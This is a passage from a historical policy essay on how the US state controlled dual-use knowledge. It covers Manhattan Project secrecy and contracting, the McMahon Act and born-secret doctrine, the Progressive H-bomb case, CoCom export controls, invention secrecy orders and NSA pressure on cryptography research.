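Newspapers kept the secret with very little legal compulsion. The Office of Censorship, which Roosevelt set up in December 1941 under the First War Powers Act, could inspect mail and cables that crossed the border. It had no power to censor the domestic press, so it asked editors to follow a voluntary code. In June 1943 it asked them not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and added several other elements to the list to disguise which one mattered. Nearly all editors complied. Anyone who leaked defence secrets could also be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917, which was ordinary law by then.

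Groves divided the project's work into compartments so that people learned only what their own task required. Even the patent lawyers worked in separate groups. Army orders and conditions of employment were enough to impose this system, but it did not keep out Soviet spies.

Congress funded the project, but most members did not know what it was for. The War Department drew on broad headings in the Army's budget, such as "Engineer Service, Army", which covered the first land purchases at Oak Ridge. In February 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and in June they told a few senators. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about Hanford in 1943 and dropped the inquiry at Stimson's request. He received a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

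The appropriations were lawful in form, and the congressional leaders who knew about the project agreed to keep funding it. But a legislature cannot judge whether an emergency justifies a programme it has not heard of. Any defence of the project based on congressional consent therefore has to rely on Congress's consent to the war effort in general.

### DuPont and the creation of an industry

Groves needed a company that could scale up a laboratory process to factory production, and in November 1942 he asked DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium plant. DuPont's managers were reluctant because the process was outside their field, nobody knew how dangerous it was, and a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked the company for its profits from the First World War. They accepted after Groves told them how urgent the government considered the work.

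Under the Hanford contract, the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar and took on the financial risk of an accident. DuPont insisted on keeping no patent rights from Hanford and intended to leave the nuclear field after the war. General Electric took over the plant in 1946.

Under the conscription law of 1940, the president also had the stronger power to place compulsory orders with manufacturers and seize the plants of those who refused. Using it would have been a poor way to obtain a plutonium factory, because no existing plant made plutonium and the Army needed the judgement of DuPont's engineers to solve problems that nobody had yet identified.

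The project also had contracts with Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, which ran plants at Oak Ridge, and with the University of California, which managed the Los Alamos laboratory. A Belgian mining company sold the project about 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore that it had shipped to New York in 1940. The nearest thing to nationalisation happened in Canada, where the government used its wartime powers in 1944 to take over Eldorado, which mined and refined the country's uranium.

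The Nuclear Museum puts the total cost at about $2 billion in 1945 dollars. Employment peaked at nearly 130,000 in the summer of 1944, and most of these workers were building plants rather than doing research. In 1939 the government had no atomic industry to take over, only some laboratories and a small trade in uranium. It paid for the new industry and therefore owned nearly everything important in it. Recent calls for an "AI Manhattan Project", by contrast, concern an industry that private investors have already built.

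### After the German threat had gone

In late 1943 the Army formed a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far German scientists had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The German programme had never passed the laboratory stage and had foundered by mid-1942, according to the notes to *The Manhattan Project*. British intelligence officers had suspected for months that the German effort was small. Groves wanted firmer proof, which came in April 1945 when the mission found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

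The German programme had stalled by mid-1942, before the Army created the Manhattan District. The seizure of land, the AAA ratings and the DuPont contract all came later. American officials were not unreasonable to proceed, because they had no reliable way of learning in 1942 that the German programme had stalled, and underestimating it could have been fatal. But the episode is a poor example of a government correctly detecting a threat to survival, because the threat turned out not to be real.

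Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay he wrote that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that this reason had disappeared. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat's account, written some forty years later, is weak evidence for Groves's exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

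Nobody in authority seems to have seriously reviewed whether to stop the project. In May 1945, as Germany surrendered, Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise on nuclear policy. On 1 June its members agreed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

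Ten days later James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to first demonstrate the weapon on a desert or a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. The committee's four scientific advisers, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, replied to proposals of this kind on 16 June. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee confirmed its advice on 21 June, though one member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later asked for Japan to be warned.

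In a petition of July 1945, which about 70 scientists signed, Szilard wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. He and Franck objected to how the government meant to use the bomb, but even with Germany defeated, neither asked it to close the plants.

There was a good case for continuing. Japan was still fighting, and American commanders planned to invade in November 1945, which could have killed tens of thousands of people or many more. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before Alsos reported, that they might use the bomb against Japan after careful thought, so officials did not invent this reason afterward. Supporters could also point to future rivals, since the physics was widely known and abandoning the work would not have stopped another government from starting its own.

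There is also a strong case that the original justification had lapsed by 1945. Japan could not threaten the survival of the United States and was nowhere near building a bomb. Shortening a war the country was already winning was a serious aim, but less so than avoiding defeat by an enemy with atomic weapons. The argument from future rivals has a different weakness. Some other state might always build the weapon later, so the argument never expires and therefore does not describe an emergency.

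The government's legal powers had not lapsed, because the War Powers Acts depended on the war as a whole, not on a German bomb specifically. Holmes's rule in *Chastleton* would not have helped a landowner at Hanford while the country was still fighting Japan. On the survival-only argument, however, the fear of Germany justifies starting the project but probably not its last nine months. This is close to Walzer's later judgement on the bombing of Japan. Anyone who thinks the government was right to continue needs a broader justification, such as saving lives in a just war.

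### Which results needed emergency law

Priority ratings would have been the hardest emergency power to replace. The District's historians wrote that without its priority "the project could not have succeeded". They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because in 1943 money alone could not reliably put a buyer ahead of the Navy for valves or machine tools. But the war caused these shortages, and a government attempting something similar in peacetime could have bought most of these goods on the open market.

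The other war powers mainly saved time. The government could have condemned the land under ordinary law and awarded the contracts through slower procedures. Delay was dangerous if Germany was ahead, as officials feared. It would also have mattered in the war with Japan, which ended less than a month after the first test explosion on 16 July 1945.

Most of what made the project work was voluntary. Physicists censored themselves before the state asked them to, editors followed a voluntary code, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. The war helped produce this cooperation, since many of these people would have refused in peacetime, but a shared belief in the danger did more than any statute. A government that invoked similar laws without that belief would probably achieve much less.

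Control by contract also left the government without a permanent law to stop private companies from entering the field. When the war ended, the government owned the plants, most of the patents and nearly all the uranium it could find, but Congress did not pass such a law until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, almost a year later.

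## 1945–1979: the permanent state monopoly on nuclear knowledge

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Army's control of atomic energy still relied partly on wartime laws that would eventually lapse. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had already drafted a bill to replace them, based on an earlier proposal by Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October. The May–Johnson bill would have set up a part-time commission with a powerful administrator and deputy, both of whom could be serving military officers.

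Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002), critics objected mainly to the power the May–Johnson bill gave the military and to its strict secrecy rules. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. He framed the choice as civilian or military control, which was a little unfair, since the May–Johnson bill also nominally provided for civilian control.

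McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and controlled only "related technical information". This line was very hard to draw. One witness told the senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". In February 1946, news broke that Soviet agents in Canada had sought atomic secrets. General Groves told senators in a closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information to the agents. Congress gave the scientists the civilian commission they wanted, but it renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and made it much stricter.

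### What the McMahon Act took

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), also known as the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan District on 1 January 1947. Congress did not declare an emergency or set an expiry date. It found that the bomb's military significance was "evident", admitted that nobody could yet tell what civilian atomic energy would do to society, and expected to revise the law from time to time.

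All fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, became the Commission's property, whoever had made it. Owners, of whom there were very few, were entitled to just compensation. No private person could own a plant capable of making enough material for a bomb. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but transferring more than a trivial amount of mined ore required a licence. The Commission could distribute small quantities of fissionable material for research and medicine. Before it licensed any industrial use, it had to report to Congress and wait 90 days.

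Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it promised to compensate existing patent holders. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to describe it to the Commission within 60 days, unless they had already done so in a patent application. Patents on civilian uses remained valid, but the Commission could license them to others for a reasonable royalty.

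Five full-time commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, ran the whole system. The armed forces kept a liaison committee, which could take disputes to the service secretaries and through them to the president. A serving or retired officer had to head the weapons division. The president had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that people often cite the act as the statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it contains nothing about their use.

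Congress gave itself a much larger role than it had during the war, when only a few of its leaders knew what they were funding. The act gave a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives the right to be "fully and currently informed". This is probably the act's clearest improvement on wartime practice.

The act created a state monopoly, the strongest form of control on the scale set out earlier. Congress passed it in peacetime, as ordinary legislation, when no other country had an atomic bomb. Its aim was to guard against a future threat to the state's survival rather than a present one.

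Britain passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946. It gave the Minister of Supply powers to inspect premises, license work and compulsorily acquire minerals and plant, but it did not automatically transfer all fissile material to the state. The act also criminalised disclosing the design of atomic plants without permission. It exempted information that was already lawfully public, and the minister could not withhold permission for information of no importance to defence. The American act had no such exception for public information.

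### Restricted Data and the born-secret doctrine

Restricted Data covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided to release. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years. If the person intended to injure the country, a jury could recommend death. The Commission could also ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law.

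Quist identifies two unique features of Restricted Data. First, information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, without any official action, and the government's only real choice is whether to release it. Second, the government need not own the information or have paid for it. A private physicist may work out a weapon design at home but may not tell anyone who lacks clearance.

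Lawyers and officials derived the doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified" from the words "all data" in the act, which contains neither phrase. The case for it is that a discovery could be so dangerous that classifying it after an official had read the paper would be too late. The objection is that a scientist may break the law by discussing an idea that no official has ever considered.

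For three decades the doctrine caused relatively little conflict, because nearly all nuclear research took place in government facilities. When the Commission objected to private research or publications, the parties usually complied. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they stopped.

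### The Baruch Plan

The McMahon Act barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. While Congress debated the bill, American diplomats were trying to design such safeguards.

In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan by a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientific author. A country needs much the same mines, plants and reactors for atomic power as for bombs, so inspectors who found a national enrichment plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants thought that relying on inspectors would fail, and proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous activities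 and leave countries to run only the safer ones. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, and other governments would have time to react before it produced a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, took it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added that violators would be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and discuss controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without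 Soviet consent.

Baruch's attack on the veto, which critics often blame for the plan's failure, made refusal easier, but the disagreement was more fundamental. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether inspection worked. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to see what version of the plan would have persuaded him to abandon it.

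International ownership was meant to reduce a danger to everyone. Its failure left only national control after 1946, under the McMahon Act, which protected one country's lead. The failure also made it unlikely that the condition Congress had set in the Act for sharing industrial information would be met.

### Soviet spies

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* notes that the test came much sooner than Americans expected. That summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Bush and Conant had been more realistic, telling Secretary Stimson in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

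Spies had helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an informant in the British civil service told Moscow about Britain's bomb project within days of the 1941 decision to start it, and that the Soviet network learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did. The most valuable known spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, who handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb closely copied that design.

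The list of spies may still be incomplete. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes described a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), he passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, and his role stayed hidden for 70 years.

Estimates of how much time this espionage saved mostly range from one to three years. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the figure at 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, which implies a saving of two or three years.

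There is some evidence that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two years. In September 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, so without the American design they could perhaps have tested their first bomb at about that time. But they had already learned from testing the American design in 1949, and espionage may have helped with the second bomb too.

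The main reason to doubt the larger estimates is that a bomb design is useless without plutonium. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and its first plutonium-producing reactor did not start until June 1948. Soviet scientists might have finished their own design while they waited for plutonium, in which case Fuchs saved them less time than a comparison of designs suggests. The physicist Yuli Khariton recalled that the uranium Soviet troops found in Germany saved about a year, which would make that uranium nearly as valuable as the whole spy ring. But the spies also supplied information about reactors and uranium separation, which could have saved time in producing fissile material. Nobody can separate these effects precisely, but two years is a reasonable middle estimate.

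Most of the known damage from espionage happened before the McMahon Act passed, so it would be unfair to blame the Act for the Soviet bomb. But the espionage shows a weakness in this kind of law. The born-secret doctrine restrains people who publish openly and obey injunctions, whereas Fuchs had a clearance and worked in secret. The Army's wartime rules did not stop him, even though they were stricter than anything a peacetime government could impose on a magazine.

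### The exclusion of Britain

The McMahon Act affected Britain more directly, by barring the United States from sharing atomic information with it. British scientists had produced the MAUD report and worked at Los Alamos, and in 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill to share atomic work, including after the war. The Senate had not seen these executive agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the senators had known about them.

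After the act passed, the two governments exchanged only limited information. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a national bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress allowed full cooperation again only in 1958, the year after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. American secrecy therefore slowed the British program and made it more expensive without stopping Britain from getting the bomb. It gave the British another reason to want a weapon that did not depend on Washington.

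Congress did not know in 1946 that Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was a spy. He confessed only in 1950. A defender of the act could still cite his case to show that the worry about British security was not foolish, but the law was equally strict with countries that had no known spies.

### A partial retreat, 1951–1964

Congress relaxed the monopoly in stages. *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951) let the Commission share some Restricted Data with other nations, including data on reactor development and uranium refining. The president first had to obtain the National Security Council's recommendation and find in writing that the exchange would not endanger American security.

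The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went much further, letting private firms own and run reactors under licence. American companies wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower had promised in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The act also changed the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 law, the Commission could release data only if this would not adversely affect the common defence, but now it had to ask whether release would create an "undue risk". Quist explains that the new wording gave officials more room for judgement and that Congress intended it to lead to more declassification. Restricted Data was still born secret, and it still covered weapon design, which the 1954 definition named for the first time.

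The government still owned all enriched uranium and plutonium, so power companies had to run their reactors on leased fuel. In August 1964, Congress ended 18 years of mandatory government ownership by allowing private ownership under licence.

The U.S. Congress also included an emergency power in section 108 of the 1954 act. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the government may suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order reactors to operate, with compensation for the owners. This power is closer to the radio clause of 1912 than to the McMahon Act, because private firms keep their property until an emergency arises.

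The gravity of the threat does not easily explain the monopoly, because Congress adopted the strictest rules when the United States alone had the bomb and loosened them after the Soviet Union had tested several, including one in August 1953 that used some thermonuclear fuel. Commerce and diplomacy better explain the change. Congress freed mainly reactor technology and kept weapon design secret, but witnesses had told it repeatedly in 1946 that a country with power reactors would be most of the way to a weapon. In 1954 Congress accepted that risk and relied on safeguards to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

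### *United States v. Progressive*

The first serious legal challenge came from *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin. Its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses, to write about nuclear secrecy. He spent about six months reading published material, visiting weapons plants with official permission and interviewing staff. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents, though some of the people he met may have let secrets slip. His article explained how a hydrogen bomb works because he wanted to show that official secrecy did little to protect the country and mainly kept citizens out of the debate.

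On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued. The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had left a narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable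 damage" to the nation or its people.

Warren explained his preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He first rejected the defence that everything in the article was already public. Bethe, now a government witness, had sworn that the published literature did not contain the design Morland described. Warren agreed that the article included vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He added that it takes skill to collect scattered facts and see which ones matter, so an article may reveal something new even if many of its parts are public.

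He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the secret was not easy to find. That inference is fairly weak, because most countries lacked the industry to build such a weapon and did not want one.

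Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not protect the magazine. Those papers were historical, the government had failed to show that they threatened much more than embarrassment, and no statute had specifically forbidden their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically forbade publication in this case. He also held that he could have issued the injunction without the act, because the danger met Stewart's standard.

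He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, and found that it threatened "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the United States".

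This reasoning has some force, since irreversible errors call for more caution. But Warren never estimated how likely the disaster was. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a government would have to read it, decide to build the weapon, spend years doing so, and then use it or provoke someone else into using one. A harm that depends on so many later decisions is hardly "immediate". If a very small chance of annihilation were enough to justify suppression, a judge could suppress a great deal of physics.

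Warren also moved between two kinds of existential threat. His formal findings concerned damage to US national security, but his most powerful passage was about human survival, and it supplied much of the ruling's persuasive force. The government had claimed only that publication would increase the risk of more countries getting the bomb, and the evidence before the court concerned that more modest danger.

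The procedure made these claims hard to test. Warren relied on written statements, did not let the lawyers cross-examine the experts and declined to appoint a panel of his own. The editors refused security clearances because these would have restricted what they could publish. They therefore could not see the secret evidence against their article, and their lawyers could see it but could not discuss it with them.

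Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered to appoint five mediators to negotiate cuts, but the magazine declined. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* calls the case one of the few in American history in which a court has stopped a publication in this way.

### How the case collapsed

The secret became harder to keep during the six months or so that the injunction lasted. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report from 1956 on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government replied that someone had declassified it by mistake, and on 15 June Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the report in the public domain. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court statements had confirmed that Morland's description was largely right, something no outsider could otherwise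 have known for certain.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy with his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against one of them, a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. The government moved to drop its cases almost immediately, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

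The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had heard argument in the magazine's appeal only days before the letter appeared. Because American federal courts decide only live disputes, the judges dismissed the case as moot once the government no longer wanted the injunction, and they did not decide whether the doctrine was constitutional. If the magazine's lawyers had not waived their right to an expedited appeal, the court might have ruled before Hansen wrote his letter.

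Either side could have lost. Much of the press had urged *The Progressive* to give way, because editors feared that a higher court would uphold the injunction and weaken press freedom generally. The government risked a ruling that it could not suppress work by private citizens who had never held a clearance, and it kept the statute intact by withdrawing. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone over the publications, which removed another chance for a court to rule.

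Quist describes the case as the only one in which the government has taken a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data. Warren's order was a preliminary one from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. It is therefore a weak legal precedent for born secrecy, even though the Atomic Energy Act has become a common historical analogy, which Mark and Scher apply to AI research.

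## 1949–2018: export licences, secret patents and cryptography

Congress gave the state a monopoly on nuclear energy, but private firms and universities went on developing most other dual-use technologies. The US government controlled these mainly by requiring licences for exports and by forbidding some inventors to disclose their patent applications. Both measures began in wartime. They were hardest to apply to cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, because ordinary businesses came to need a technology that intelligence agencies wanted to keep scarce.

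### From wartime embargo to peacetime licence

In July 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment, and in 1942 it added civilian goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) dates the modern system to the 1940 law. After the war Congress declared that it wanted to eliminate emergency controls, yet it kept extending this one. At first it did so because the war had ruined farms and factories in Europe and East Asia, and foreign buyers were pushing up the price of American goods.

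The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed controls to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy or guard national security. Congress meant it to expire in 1951 but, after the Korean War began, renewed it almost unchanged for nearly twenty years. The Commerce Department ran the licensing system and consulted other departments, including Defense. Until 1969 the act did not oblige officials to tell an exporter why they had refused a licence.

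An American embargo would achieve little if the Soviet Union could buy the same machine in West Germany, so in 1949 the United States and its main European allies formed the Coordinating Committee (CoCom). It met in Paris and was not established by treaty. Japan and most NATO members eventually joined. CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Each government issued its own licences, but a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to request an exception, and any other member could block the request.

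America's allies wanted to trade more with communist countries than Washington did. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. During the Korean War CoCom's members adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957 and other members followed.

American companies complained that their own government's list was longer than CoCom's. In 1969 some told Congress that officials would allow a product to be exported only after a foreign rival had matched it, and by then the rival had won the customer. Congress replaced the 1949 act that year. The new act still let officials restrict goods that were available elsewhere, but required them to report their reasons to Congress. In 1977 Congress told officials to consider a country's relations with the United States and its ability to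 prevent resale, rather than decide solely on whether its government was communist.

### What CoCom cost and achieved

The best-known estimate of the cost of export controls comes from a 1987 study by a National Academies panel under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff. The panel put the direct loss to the American economy in 1985 at about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Most of the lost sales were to other Western countries, where buyers turned to suppliers with less paperwork. The figure is rough because it relies on assumptions about sales that never took place. The panel still favoured controls that all the allies applied, but thought most unilateral ones did more harm than good.

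It is harder to establish whether CoCom weakened the Soviet armed forces. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave the French intelligence service documents describing a large Soviet programme to steal Western technology or buy it illegally. The Soviet government would not have needed this programme if it could have bought the technology freely, so the controls evidently restricted things it wanted. However, the documents also recorded many successful acquisitions.

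In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by supplying a Leningrad shipyard with equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to track, although quieter ones had begun to appear before the equipment arrived.

The Congressional Research Service credits export controls with part of the Soviet collapse but offers no evidence. More plausibly, they delayed some Soviet weapons and made them more expensive. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member the right to block another's sale. The alliance's strictest control therefore ended soon after the threat it was meant to counter, while the American licensing system continued.

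### How a secrecy order works

By 1951 the wartime laws on secret patents were about to lapse because the United States was making peace with Japan. Congress replaced them with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Truman signed on 1 February 1952. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the procedure in six steps.

1. **Screening.** If the government has a property interest in an invention, the agency concerned can ask for secrecy directly. For any other application, the Commissioner of Patents decides whether disclosure "might" harm national security, and if so lets defence agencies inspect it.
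2. **Order.** If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. He has no power to disagree.
3. **Duties.** The inventor may not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad without consent. A knowing breach can bring two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of any claim against the government.
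4. **Renewal.** An order lasts one year, and the agency must affirm that the national interest still requires it before the Commissioner can renew it. In a war, orders last until a year after hostilities. In a declared national emergency, they last until six months after it ends.
5. **Appeal.** The owner of the application can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
6. **Compensation.** The inventor can claim for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

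A separate rule gives officials time to do this. For an invention made in the United States, an applicant must wait six months after filing a US patent application before filing abroad, unless the Commissioner grants a licence.

The best argument for secrecy orders is that a patent application explains how to make the invention. In 1950 the Navy's patent lawyer told Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of its secret hull paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that they could learn everything from the patent application. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) repeats this story but adds that the Navy later developed another such paint, patented it without a secrecy order and advertised it to licensees.

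The committee's main criticism was that Congress had never explained why invention secrecy should exist in peacetime. In 1951 Congress had tried to limit secrecy orders by requiring yearly renewals. But the national emergency that Truman declared over Korea in December 1950 remained in effect, so for 27 years officials could leave orders in force without reviewing them. The National Emergencies Act ended the emergency's legal effects in September 1978, and the six-month extension that followed ran out in March 1979. Many of the inventions under secrecy orders were obsolete by the time the renewal requirement first had real effect.

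A secrecy order could outlast its purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap, which it could destroy only in a special furnace. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology was no longer new, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

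### Compensation, cost and the current count

Compensation has been rare. Defence officials told the committee of 29 administrative claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the services' patent board had requested. Ten had been denied. The largest settlements went to ITT, which received $1 million and further licence fees for a radar invention in 1961, and to General Electric in 1977. These companies had the means to wait decades. A lone inventor has to prove what a product would have earned, even though the order kept it secret.

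Secrecy also harms people who never learn of the invention. The economist Daniel Gross studied the wartime orders, nearly all of which ended around 1945, so applications from 1940 stayed secret for much longer than those from 1945. *Fact of the Week* (2019), published by the technology policy institute ITIF, reports his finding that later patents cited the 1945 group 15 per cent more often than the 1940 group. Citations are a crude measure of influence, but the result is consistent with the expectation that secrecy keeps inventors from building on earlier work. Gross also thought the orders had been fairly effective at keeping the technology out of public view.

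*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. That was more than the 6,149 at the end of 1958 and almost twice the total of about 3,500 in 1980. In the 2024 fiscal year, officials rescinded 40 orders and imposed 356 new ones, nearly three times as many as the year before, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force. The only figure for the 2025 fiscal year, 6,543, comes from a less official source, a patent lawyer's video called *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026).

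The total number of secrecy orders overstates the burden on private inventors. Most orders cover government-sponsored work, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted, and 145 of the new orders in 2024 were the mildest type, which mainly enforces export rules. Private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, but from 2020 to 2024 the annual number ranged from 0 to 29. The agencies have not published their current criteria, so outsiders cannot judge whether these were the right inventions to suppress.

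### The order on George Davida

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the expert cryptographers in the United States. Banks and computer networks then began to need encryption, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. University research in cryptography grew quickly.

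In April 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed to protect computers from intruders. His chancellor protested and newspapers took up the case. The agency then discovered that the material had already appeared in print, and the order was lifted within weeks. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, blamed "a bureaucratic error" by middle managers and set up a committee to review requests for secrecy orders.

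Inman still defended the principle, arguing that an inventor who seeks a patent wants to profit from an idea, so academic freedom was not at stake. The House Committee on Government Operations replied with the example of the Goodyear tyre company, which was patenting a method of destroying toxic waste so that it could give the method to the public.

Inman personally approved another secrecy order that year, on a voice scrambler for radio designed by Carl Nicolai and three partners. His reviewers had disagreed about whether it deserved secrecy, and he said that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". The government withdrew this order too after publicity. Inman's rule set a surprisingly low standard for silencing private inventors, since it was enough for officials to be unsure.

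The National Security Agency (NSA) also had influence over research funding. The National Science Foundation was sending it every cryptography proposal to review. In August 1980 the Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his project, which the NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might later classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected.

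### Voluntary review

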